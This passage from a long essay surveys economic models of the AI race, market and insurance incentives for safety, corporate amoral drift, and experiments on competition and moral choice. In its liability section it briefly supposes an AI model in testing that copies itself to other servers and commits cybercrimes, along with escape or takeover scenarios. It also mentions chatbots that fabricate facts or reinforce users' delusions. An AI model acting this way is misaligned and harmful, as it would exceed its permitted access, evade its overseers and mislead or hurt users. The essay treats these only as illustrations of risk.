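In this simplified model, teams choose their level of safety once, can't respond to each other, and always give up speed for safety at the same rate. The recommendations are to reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Teams that cared only about whether the AI worked would take every precaution, so good intentions do matter in the model. But the formulas assume that all the teams feel the same enmity, so they don't show what one well-meaning team can achieve among rivals.

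### More firms, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model closer to the economics of the present industry. Firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm splits limited resources, such as chips and researchers, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises the firm's chance of being first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of doom (the paper's term) but delays arrival.

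If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, because more rivals are trying to reach AGI first. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. This is their main warning about fragmentation, and it runs against the usual economic advice that more competition is better for the public.

They also find a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that does it, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained why to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

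Suppose five firms are racing to build AGI. Winning is worth 100, but there is a 60% chance that AGI leads to doom, which costs every firm 100. The winner's expected payoff is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so no firm would want to build AGI if it were alone. But a firm that drops out while the other four continue still faces the 60% chance of doom, so its expected payoff is −60. If it stays in, it has a one-in-five chance of the prize, which adds 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 8, for a total of −52. Each firm therefore does better by staying in, although all five would prefer that nobody raced.

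A firm in that position can sincerely ask for regulation while it spends billions on the race. Bueno de Mesquita told the school that such calls "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint", because a common rule relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up. The Staffordshire potters who petitioned for shorter hours in 1863 gave the same reason. The model weakens one charge of hypocrisy against AI leaders, but it can't show that they are sincere, because a firm that wanted to shut out newcomers would ask for much the same rules. Such a firm could even cite the model in its favor, since consolidation into fewer firms can improve welfare in some versions of it.

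Limits on computing power, a popular proposal, have mixed effects. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI forward, but they can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on whether the industry is above or below the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer, because each firm spends part of them on safety. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety first could also help by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

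In this model, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly can lead its competitors to slow down too, unlike the saint in the 15%/30% game. The commitment can leave everyone better off, including the firm that made it. This is close to Amodei's hope for a Race to the Top, although the firm must first convince its rivals that it will keep the commitment.

### Rivals that can see each other

Real developers watch each other's releases and can change speed at any time, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this. In its model, each of two firms chooses its speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing), and each firm's capability is the sum of its past progress.

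A safety threshold rises alongside them at a fixed speed, *g*, between zero and one. It represents how capable an AI system can be before it outruns alignment research and the institutions meant to control it. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Once the leader is above it, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard is higher the further the leader is above the threshold. A pause does not remove the hazard at once, because existing models stay above the threshold until it catches up.

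Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's. If both advance together, both earn more. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed forever with what they call pacing. A pacing firm moves up to the threshold and then advances only as fast as the threshold does, and a leader waits for its rival to catch up. To make the comparison they boil the danger down to one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it really is. Three regions follow:

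- **Effective hazard below (1 − *g*)(α − β).** Racing is an equilibrium, and firms that are level at the threshold can't sustain permanent pacing.
- **Effective hazard between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Effective hazard above (1 − *g*)α.** Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the danger is smaller than that, they would rather race even if they trusted each other completely, so they don't face a collective-action problem. The rest of the public might badly want a slowdown, but these firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the wider damage.

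Trust matters when the effective hazard lies between the two limits. In one example the limits are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. Two firms that are level at the threshold would each get 0.4 by pacing forever and about 0.345 by racing forever, relative to their starting profits. If a leader with a small advantage slows down alone until its rival catches up, and both then race, the leader gets 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. A leader that expects its rival to race therefore races as well, although both would be better off pacing.

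A slowdown also depends on timing. A leader already far above the threshold prefers to race on, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave both firms exposed to danger for too long. Two firms that could have honoured a slowdown when the leader was closer to the threshold may no longer find it worthwhile a year later.

In the middle region, the firms can slow down without government intervention if each paces for as long as the other does and threatens to race forever after any breach. Under some further conditions on the hazard, this threat sustains pacing exactly when both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. Contrary to an assumption in the argument from constraint, a company in this model can make its rival take the same care by threatening to race. But the model has only two firms and no new entrants, safety improves at the same speed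 whatever anyone spends on it, and each firm sees the other's progress immediately.

Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that developers can see each other's progress. Developers test models internally before releasing them, so a rival sees only what a firm could do some months ago. A firm that secretly races during that delay builds a lead of (1 − *g*) times its length. If safety advances at half of racing speed and the delay is six months, the firm gains a lead equal to three months of racing, which it keeps when the rival starts racing in reply. Pacing fails with any delay if the hazard is below the lower limit, and holds with any delay if the hazard is above the upper limit. Between the two limits, it holds only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies, such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, so that secret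 racing would be discovered sooner.

This result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safer, because firms can use information differently in the two models. Armstrong's teams choose once, so a team that knows a rival's capability learns only how much risk it needs to take to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, so each can catch the other cheating. Because developers release new AI models several times a year, Fudenberg and Koh's account is more realistic, at least until the final sprint that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

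### How much of the race comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a numerical model of a takeoff period. The period starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when AI is better than the top human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Five per cent always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A developer that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three.

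Slowing down gives safety knowledge time to accumulate, so developers know more when they reach each dangerous stage. It also lengthens the time spent with dangerous models. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only prolong the danger, and in Gan's calculations neither racing developers nor developers bound by a common rule would slow down.

| Situation | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
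|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule chosen to maximise the developers' joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

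Gan explains the gap between 18 and 69 months with what he calls the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay lowers the total accumulated hazard. Under a common rule, the developers accept another month if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25%, the monthly cost of getting the money later. A racing developer ignores the losses a catastrophe would cause the other two, which raises this threshold by 0.5 points, and its fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5 points. The racing developer therefore waits another month only if that lowers the hazard by about 8.3%, 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

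The contest for the prize and the shared hazard have different remedies, so it matters which does more damage. If speed no longer helped to win the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between 75% and the 6% reached under the common rule. If each developer instead counted the full danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance would fall only to 33%, leaving 39% of the gap due to the contest. The two forces multiply each other, so the share due to each depends on which one Gan removes first. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

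That split depends on how dangerous the takeoff is. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average, less than the ignored harm to other developers.

Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves, compared with just over half for the saint in the two-firm game. Near the equilibrium, rivals respond to restraint by speeding up if the prize is small compared with the rest of the companies' value.

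More safety research helps less when developers are racing, because they use some of the extra safety to go faster. If all three had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would raise research to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would then be 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety spending. Gan therefore doubts that safety audits alone, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, would slow the race.

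If every developer published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would feel the full effect of its own research on the danger. This would slow them to the pace of the common rule. Gan admits that real open-source releases come with delays, leave out private research and also reach foreign rivals.

Many of the inputs to Gan's model are assumptions, including the 18 months. That figure, the 75% and the number of developers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that computing power doubles every six months, that the prize makes up half of the companies' combined value, and that racing developers spend half their computing power on research. Nobody measured how much arriving early improves the odds of winning the prize. Gan chose the value that makes developers race at the assumed speed, which gives a developer with a one-year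 lead 2.5 times better odds against a given rival. That choice partly explains the contest's large share in the baseline.

Gan reports that no strength of contest can explain the assumed racing speed if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. In the second case, ordinary impatience and disregard for other developers' losses are enough to make developers race even faster than assumed. Surveys of AI researchers give a median risk of 5% to 10%, though they ask about AI in general and not about a takeoff at full speed. If those researchers are right, the prize may explain much less of the race than Gan's main figures suggest.

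A contest can also waste money without endangering anybody. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models a market where the winner takes most of the revenue and firms commit more capital than the technology's benefits to society justify, as investors did in the railway manias of the 19th century. Anthropic's $417 billion of commitments may therefore be a sign of a race, but we can infer little from them about how the company trades speed against safety.

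### Whether it is a prisoner's dilemma

People who argue that the race can't stop often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control agreement on superintelligence looked extremely unstable, because falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a simple model to dispute the prisoner's dilemma description.

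Two sides choose whether to build a superintelligence. If neither does, both get zero. A side that builds alone wins, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner gets W and the loser gets −W. With probability *p*, however, the winner loses control of its AI and both sides get −D instead. A side that breaks a joint pause can therefore expect (1 − *p*) × W − *p* × D, which is better than keeping the pause only if *p* is less than W / (W + D).

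The limit is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the limit the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each hunter prefers the stag if the others will help and the hare if they won't. The essay points out that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could hold without enforcement once each side was sure the other would comply. The hard part would be verifying that nobody was building in secret.

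The game with risks of 40% and 75% is also a stag hunt, as is the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries and likewise finds four kinds of situation, and a race is the only stable outcome in just one of them. People who claim that AI developers are bound to race therefore need evidence about the payoffs, which they seldom provide.

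In a stag hunt, a company that does not trust its rivals still has reason to build. In the essay's model, building is the better response to a rival that is building, unless doom is certain. Experiments are needed to show how real people choose when both outcomes are possible. The payoff of zero for a joint pause also assumes that no third party builds in the meantime. A commenter on the essay objected that, for a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing, winning might be at least as good as doom would be bad.

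The two sides may also disagree about the risk. Suppose that one firm in the two-firm game believes the risks are 40% and 75%, while its rival believes they are 15% and 30%. The rival goes fast whatever the worried firm does. Knowing this, the worried firm expects a payoff of 12.5 from going fast and 12 from being careful, so it goes fast too, even though it believes the race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. One optimistic firm is therefore enough to start the race, and the worried firm's leaders can honestly warn the public while taking part. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a similar disagreement can lead the country in front to pause while the one behind sprints. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, that situation ends when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its chip supply is cut off.

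The answer also depends on whose losses the firms count. In the two-firm game, a catastrophe leaves each firm with zero, as bankruptcy would. Suppose the person in charge of each firm instead counts a catastrophe as a loss of 150, because it would kill people. If the risk is 15% when one firm is fast and 30% when both are, the payoffs become 46 each if both firms are careful, 45.5 for a lone fast firm, −5.5 for its careful rival, and −10 each if both are fast. Each firm now does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, even though the risks are the same ones that made speed the better choice before.

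Liability law could do the same. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, calculates how much liability would make waiting worthwhile again for a developer, and argues that the race can stop only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves. But no developer could pay for the largest accidents. Unless its shareholders also care about the people who would be hurt, or fear for their own lives, their payoffs are still those in the top row of the table, where speed dominates.

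## When profit rewards safety and when it does not

Models of a race for one prize assume that working on safety slows a company down. They leave out the many cases where safety attracts customers. Passengers avoid an airline after a crash, and a law firm will drop a chatbot that invents court cases. So even a company with no race to win has some reason to be careful. The strength of that reason depends largely on who gets hurt and whether they can take their money elsewhere.

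### Harms that customers notice

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt a company's own customers from accidents that hurt outsiders, and small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million. Trout gives these examples for AI:

| | Customers suffer | Outsiders suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a chatbot's bad advice | A model reproduces somebody's copyrighted work |
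| Rare and very large | A coding agent puts a bug into a major platform, and systems shut down widely | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits serious cybercrimes |

Market pressure works best on the small accidents that hurt customers. Chatbots sometimes "hallucinate", or present made-up claims as fact. In 2024 Air Canada lost a case after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund. Cautious buyers such as banks hesitate to buy unreliable systems, so a developer that fixed hallucinations would win a lot of business. Trout expects developers to spend heavily on this problem voluntarily, and fierce competition should make them spend more.

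A victim of a fake intimate image can't punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere, because the customer is the person who made the image. That person may prefer the product with the fewest safeguards.

Customers can also suffer harm without noticing it. Trout mentions companies that collect users' data in ways that may hurt them years later, and chatbots that slowly reinforce a user's delusions. Business customers can't easily foresee what a system will do once thousands of their staff rely on it. In economists' models, companies generally take less care when buyers are less able to judge a product's safety.

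The market gives developers the least incentive to prevent rare catastrophes. A developer that removes a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster gains little from doing so, since its product would probably have looked just as safe anyway. Trout believes that developers neglect these risks, and cites press reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer of them chose "much more" when the question listed biased decisions as part of safety research, and Trout infers that catastrophes worried them most. But the survey asked for opinions about a whole field, so it is weak evidence of what any one company spends.

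### Building on somebody else's model

Air Canada, and not the maker of any underlying model, had to answer for what the chatbot told the passenger. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an industry where this always happens. One company, the provider, rents out a language model, and several competing firms, such as travel agencies, build products on it. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. They act in this order:

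1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train the model on.
2. Each firm negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, using data from its own line of work.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

More safety data makes accidents rarer, though each extra batch helps less than the one before. The provider pays nothing when an accident happens, but it still has a reason to spend on safety data, because a safer model saves the firms money and the provider gets part of that saving through a higher fee.

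Competition pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand by taking sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the firm, but they mostly move money from one firm to another. Suppose that five firms sell fairly close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. Under Tsoy's formulas, each firm's safety level is then 1.9 times the level that maximises industry profit.

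They may still spend too little. If the benchmark also includes what customers gain from cheaper products, two firms with less similar products (0.5 on the same scale) end up about 13% below the best level. More competitors can also lower safety. With close substitutes, going from two firms to five cuts each firm's safety level by about 20%, because each sells less and saves less from every improvement. In a very large market, the provider may take over all the safety work, since each improvement benefits many firms.

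The provider tends to spend too little because it receives only part of what it saves the firms. Suppose it gets half of the saving through a flat subscription fee, and the work its data save the firms grows with the square root of the amount of data. It then collects a quarter of the data that would maximize industry profit. The firms would pay jointly for it to collect more, but each negotiates alone.

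This shortfall may not make the final products any less safe. As long as the firms do some safety training of their own, they fill the gap exactly, but they waste money by each doing work that the provider could have done once for everyone. The products end up less safe only if the provider should have gone beyond the level that the firms would reach by themselves.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only lower-impact errors that shrink steadily as safety data grow. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes a product less useful or delays it, which removes the trade-off between speed and safety that drives the race models. The analysis is good support for the claim that profit rewards care when accidents hurt a paying business, but it does not apply to an AI model that escapes during testing.

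### Paying for what is easy to measure

A company that wants safety still has to get its staff to produce it. In the 1980s, American reformers proposed paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics replied that teachers would stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of what the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) showed that the critics could be right even if the tests were accurate and teachers responded strongly to money.

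A worker with 40 hours to divide between two equally tiring tasks will spend all 40 on the first if it pays a bonus of $10 an hour and the second pays $5. An employer who wants both done must reward them equally. If nobody can measure the second task, the employer can't pay a bonus for it, and so shouldn't pay one for the first either. The best contract may then be a fixed salary, which relies on people doing a reasonable amount of both without a bonus.

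The same reasoning applies to a factory that pays by the piece, where workers may make shoddy goods or wear out the machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting the work so that one person does the measurable tasks for a strong bonus and another does the rest for steadier pay.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper does not discuss AI, but Trout makes a related point about rare disasters, borrowed from John Downer's book *Rational Accidents* (2024). Managers keep a post for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter, so it is hard to reward them for preventing an accident that might never have happened. A product launch and its revenue are visible at once. If a developer rewarded its staff mainly for launches, Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict hurried safety tests even if everyone cared about safety. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happens without knowing how developers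 set bonuses and promotions.

### Amoral drift

Shareholders often have consciences too. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) explain how a company can still end up behaving worse than most of its owners would like, which they call amoral drift.

Suppose a company is worth 100, and a harmful policy would raise its value to 110 but cause outsiders 30 in losses. If the shareholders give outsiders' losses half the weight of their own, they compare 100 with 110 − 15 = 95 and vote against the policy. Any shareholder who gives those losses more than a third of the weight of their own would do the same.

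Then a bidder who cares only about money offers 108 for any shares that people will sell. After taking control, the bidder will adopt the policy and force out the remaining shareholders at 104. A small shareholder has two cases to consider:

- **The bid fails.** Those who sold have 108 and can buy their shares back for 100.
- **The bid succeeds.** Those who sold have 108, while those who held on get 104.

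Selling pays better in both cases. A shareholder with a small stake almost certainly won't decide the outcome, so they don't feel responsible for the damage and they sell. When enough others reason the same way, the bidder gets a company worth 110 for 108 or less. Directors who expect this may adopt the harmful policy themselves to keep their jobs.

There is no matching profit in buying a harmful company to clean it up. A bidder who wanted to end the harmful policy would have to pay 110 for a company that would be worth 100 without it. Everyone who wants the change would prefer that someone else pay for it.

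The result depends on how shareholders think about responsibility. According to ProMarket, an online publication on the economics of business and politics, drift follows if shareholders judge an act only by its consequences. Followers of Kant would instead ask what would happen if everybody did the same, and so would keep their shares.

Hart and Zingales concede that American law now prevents most bids of this kind. Courts make it very hard to pay the remaining shareholders much less, and a common defence, the poison pill, in effect forces a bidder to win a vote first. They think some drift persists because directors wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximise the share price. Martin Shkreli, who ran the drug company Turing, gave that excuse for raising the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold. Hart and Zingales reply that he could have refused to raise it without fear of a lawsuit.

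Competition can reduce the profit that shareholders give up by refusing to do harm. Suppose a product costs 60 to make by a harmful method and 80 by a clean one. At a price of 100, choosing the clean method means giving up 20 of profit. If rivals push the price down to 70, the harmful method earns only 10 and the clean one loses money, so shareholders give up just 10 by closing the business. Managers and workers may not want it to close, though, and a rival may take over the customers and do the damage anyway. An AI company thinking of stopping alone faces the same problem with rivals.

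The takeover explanation fits Anthropic poorly, because no bidder could win control without the founders' votes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, instead attributes the pressure for profit to employees and technology partners. OpenAI and Anthropic designed unusual structures to protect their boards from shareholders, but then gave large stakes in future profits to these two groups, which they can hardly do without. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 but took him back within days, after staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, an investor that also supplied the company's computing power.

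Hart and Zingales list several ways for a founder to resist drift, including shares with extra votes, a board that picks its own successors, and regular shareholder votes on company policy. They doubt that a benefit corporation would do much, because courts rarely overrule directors' business decisions.

Boards that can overrule investors also carry risks. In a paper whose abstract LexBlog reprints, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard compare OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where self-appointed guardians of the company's mission could overrule its owner, Unilever. They conclude that the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. This is weak evidence because it is a single case, but Fried and Reiter know of no other company that tried such an arrangement before OpenAI and Anthropic.

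### Damage larger than the company

The threat of having to pay damages deters a company only up to the value of its assets. Shareholders normally have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $400 billion in damage. The expected damage is $4 billion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. A precaution that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would save the public $2 billion in expected damage but save the developer only $0.25 billion. A manager who thinks only of profit will refuse it, even if the courts work perfectly.

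Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout cites strong evidence of the effect in studies of environmental damage, but was surprised to find that it is not the main problem with the largest AI developers. He tested whether developers could pay a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could easily pay it, but many of the start-ups could not, based on 2025 figures. Anthropic has since raised enough cash to cover it.

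The $20 billion figure is sensible for testing what insurance could add. It is poorly suited to testing whether the threat of damages deters the worst accidents, because an internet takeover of the kind Amodei fears would still cost more than any start-up could pay.

Owners also stand to lose the company's future profits. When Anthropic listed, the market valued it at more than ten times its cash, and a ruinous accident would wipe out most of that value. This gives owners a strong reason for care if an accident is the most likely way for the company to fail. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company that mainly fears liability may take too much care, while one that mainly fears poor sales takes too little. Trout thinks AI start-ups worry more about falling behind than about liability.

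Governments may weaken the threat further by rescuing an industry they consider vital. But a disaster could instead lead them to shut much of the industry down, as Japan did with its nuclear reactors after Fukushima.

Making developers liable for more harm would help in some cases. In an extension of Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider has no effect, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. Adding new liability raises safety spending if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the new liability mainly lowers everyone's profits and may reduce safety spending.

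### What an insurer could change

Insurance turns the risk of a rare disaster into a yearly cost. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss, an insurer must charge at least $200 million a year to cover it. If better testing halves the risk, and the insurer can see that it does, the premium should fall by $100 million. A manager can then point to a benefit from the testing in the same year. Insurers can also inspect a company, insist on precautions or refuse to cover it.

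But insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful, since somebody else will pay. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance makes the world safer only if the insurer's checks reduce risk more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers have sometimes failed at this by underpricing risks to win customers or accepting paperwork in place of real precautions.

Developers already insure against many small accidents, but the rare and very large ones are mostly uninsured because existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for any single claim. Developers have little reason to ask for more coverage. A company that expects bankruptcy to limit its losses gains nothing by insuring against losses beyond that limit, and confident founders tend to underrate the danger.

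Trout therefore wants governments to require the main developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Competing developers would in effect pay for shared safety research and check on one another. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, would leave everyday accidents to the ordinary insurance market, where he sees little sign of failure.

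Nuclear power is the model for this. American reactor operators already had liability insurance in 1979, but it did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. Afterwards, operators set up an inspection body because they feared that one more careless plant could ruin them all. Their mutual insurer covers only members of that body and uses the body's inspections to help set prices. Trout credits these arrangements and the threat of government action with a large improvement in safety.

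An AI mutual would have far less information to work with, because no AI accident on that scale has happened and nobody knows how likely one is. A $20 billion policy would leave most of a $400 billion loss uncovered, so its price would reflect only a small part of the danger. No policy can cover extinction, but Trout hopes that efforts to prevent smaller catastrophes would make it less likely too, which is true only if the same precautions work against both.

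## Experiments on competition and moral choice

The race models assume that developers follow their payoffs exactly. Real people may refuse money on principle, copy a rival without calculating, or misunderstand the game. Several of the models also have two stable outcomes, one careful and one fast, and the mathematics alone doesn't determine which one real people would reach.

### A race for two pounds

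In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the race into a game. They recruited paid volunteers through Prolific, an online study platform, and matched them in pairs, with each player running an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

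Choosing Unsafe sped players up, but only at the end of the race did the winner, or both players after a tie, risk a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The cap greatly changes what players can expect to earn. The table shows expected earnings, in units, for a nine-round race (the average length under these rules), and how often people chose Unsafe after the first round.

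| Cap on the risk | Each player's earnings if both always choose Safe | Each player's earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices people made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

With the 10% cap, two players who choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who choose Safe, so they have no shared interest in slowing down. With the higher caps, both players would do much better if both stayed Safe, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

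Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their predictions before collecting any data, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results. They expected people to play Safe more often with the 90% cap than with the 60% cap. They also expected people who chose riskier coin-flip bets beforehand to play Unsafe more often in the race. Instead, players behaved almost identically with the two caps, and those who chose riskier bets did not play Unsafe more often.

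The researchers added the 10% cap later. People chose Unsafe more often with it, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for players' backgrounds and for paired players' influence on each other. The groups were also quite different, since South Africans made up 69% of the players with the 10% cap and 23% of those with the 60% cap.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 people made after the first round. The clearest was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, which would turn a 50% chance into about 65%. Players who had fallen behind or had opened with an Unsafe choice also took more risks.

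The paper takes its title from the effect of falling behind, but that result is fragile. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce a pattern that strong less than 5% of the time. That probability is 4.8% in one version of the analysis and 11.3% in a version that leaves out the player's opening move. The pattern also reverses for players who had chosen Unsafe themselves in the previous round.

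The effect of the rival's last choice is more robust. But in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, it is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance.

Anyone who looks for many patterns after seeing the data will find some by chance, so a new experiment must confirm these results. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that each choice depends on everything both players did earlier, so their figures don't prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

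The experiment cannot show that competition made people reckless, because every player had a rival and a prize to win, and only the cap on the risk differed. Some players might have chosen Unsafe even without a rival, because it paid more. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe in most of the race models hurts everyone.

### Mice, money and markets

To learn what competition does, researchers have to compare people who compete with people who don't. *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) is a famous example, comparing individual decisions with decisions made in markets. Participants watched a video of mice suffocating in gas, then could either take money or save the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that were due to die anyway, and the researchers bought and looked after the ones that participants saved.

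When people chose alone between taking €10 and saving a mouse's life, 46% took the money. In the market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. There, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a market with many buyers and sellers, the price of a mouse's life fell steeply.

The comparison had a flaw, though. People who decided alone did so once, while the sellers traded for ten rounds, and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price that each seller accepted in any round. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two differences. Their participants, students in Zurich, could share 20 Swiss francs with a partner, or the researchers would give 60 francs to a charity for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. In a separate group, 61 of 62 people expected others to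 consider taking the money socially inappropriate. These are the shares of people who would give up the surgery for 10 francs or less:

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without bargaining | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The gap between a single decision without bargaining and ten rounds in a market is nearly the same as the one Falk and Szech found. But the market made no significant difference when the number of rounds was the same, so repetition explains the gap.

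Repetition has an effect partly because the analysis uses each person's lowest price, so anyone who gave in once in ten rounds counts as having taken the money. If each person's median price is used instead, the share is about 57% both with and without a market, still well above 41%. People did not become steadily more callous over the ten rounds. About 60% of those who decided without bargaining changed their price at least once, and Bartling and colleagues suggest that a generous choice in one round may have made people feel entitled to be selfish in another.

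A developer that promises to hold back unsafe models is in a similar position. It faces the choice again with every release, and a single lapse breaks the promise.

Bartling and colleagues do not claim that markets are harmless. They cite an earlier experiment by Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao (2015), in which firms could make a product cheaply by harming a third party or pay more to make it without causing harm. Many buyers paid extra for the harmless version, and stronger competition among sellers did not generally change that. But buyers showed less concern for the third party than people who made a comparable choice outside a market.

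Other critics thought that Falk and Szech had read too much into their results. Luetge and Rusch (2013) argued in *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets* that the moral effects of a real market depend mostly on the rules around it, and that the experiment could not show which alternative to markets would do less harm. Breyer and Weimann (2013) argued in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* that the results should be interpreted in exactly the opposite way from Falk and Szech's interpretation.

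Falk and Szech's reply to Luetge and Rusch lists three ways in which a market could weaken people's scruples. Traders see others making deals and conclude this is normal. The two sides of a deal share the guilt. In a large market, each trader can think somebody else will make the deal if they don't, which Falk and Szech call "replacement logic". They report a similar effect in groups without a market, where no single member felt decisive. Hart and Zingales's small shareholder, who sells to a ruthless bidder because one vote won't matter, follows the same logic, as does a developer who says somebody else would build the technology anyway.

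### Forty-five experiments at once

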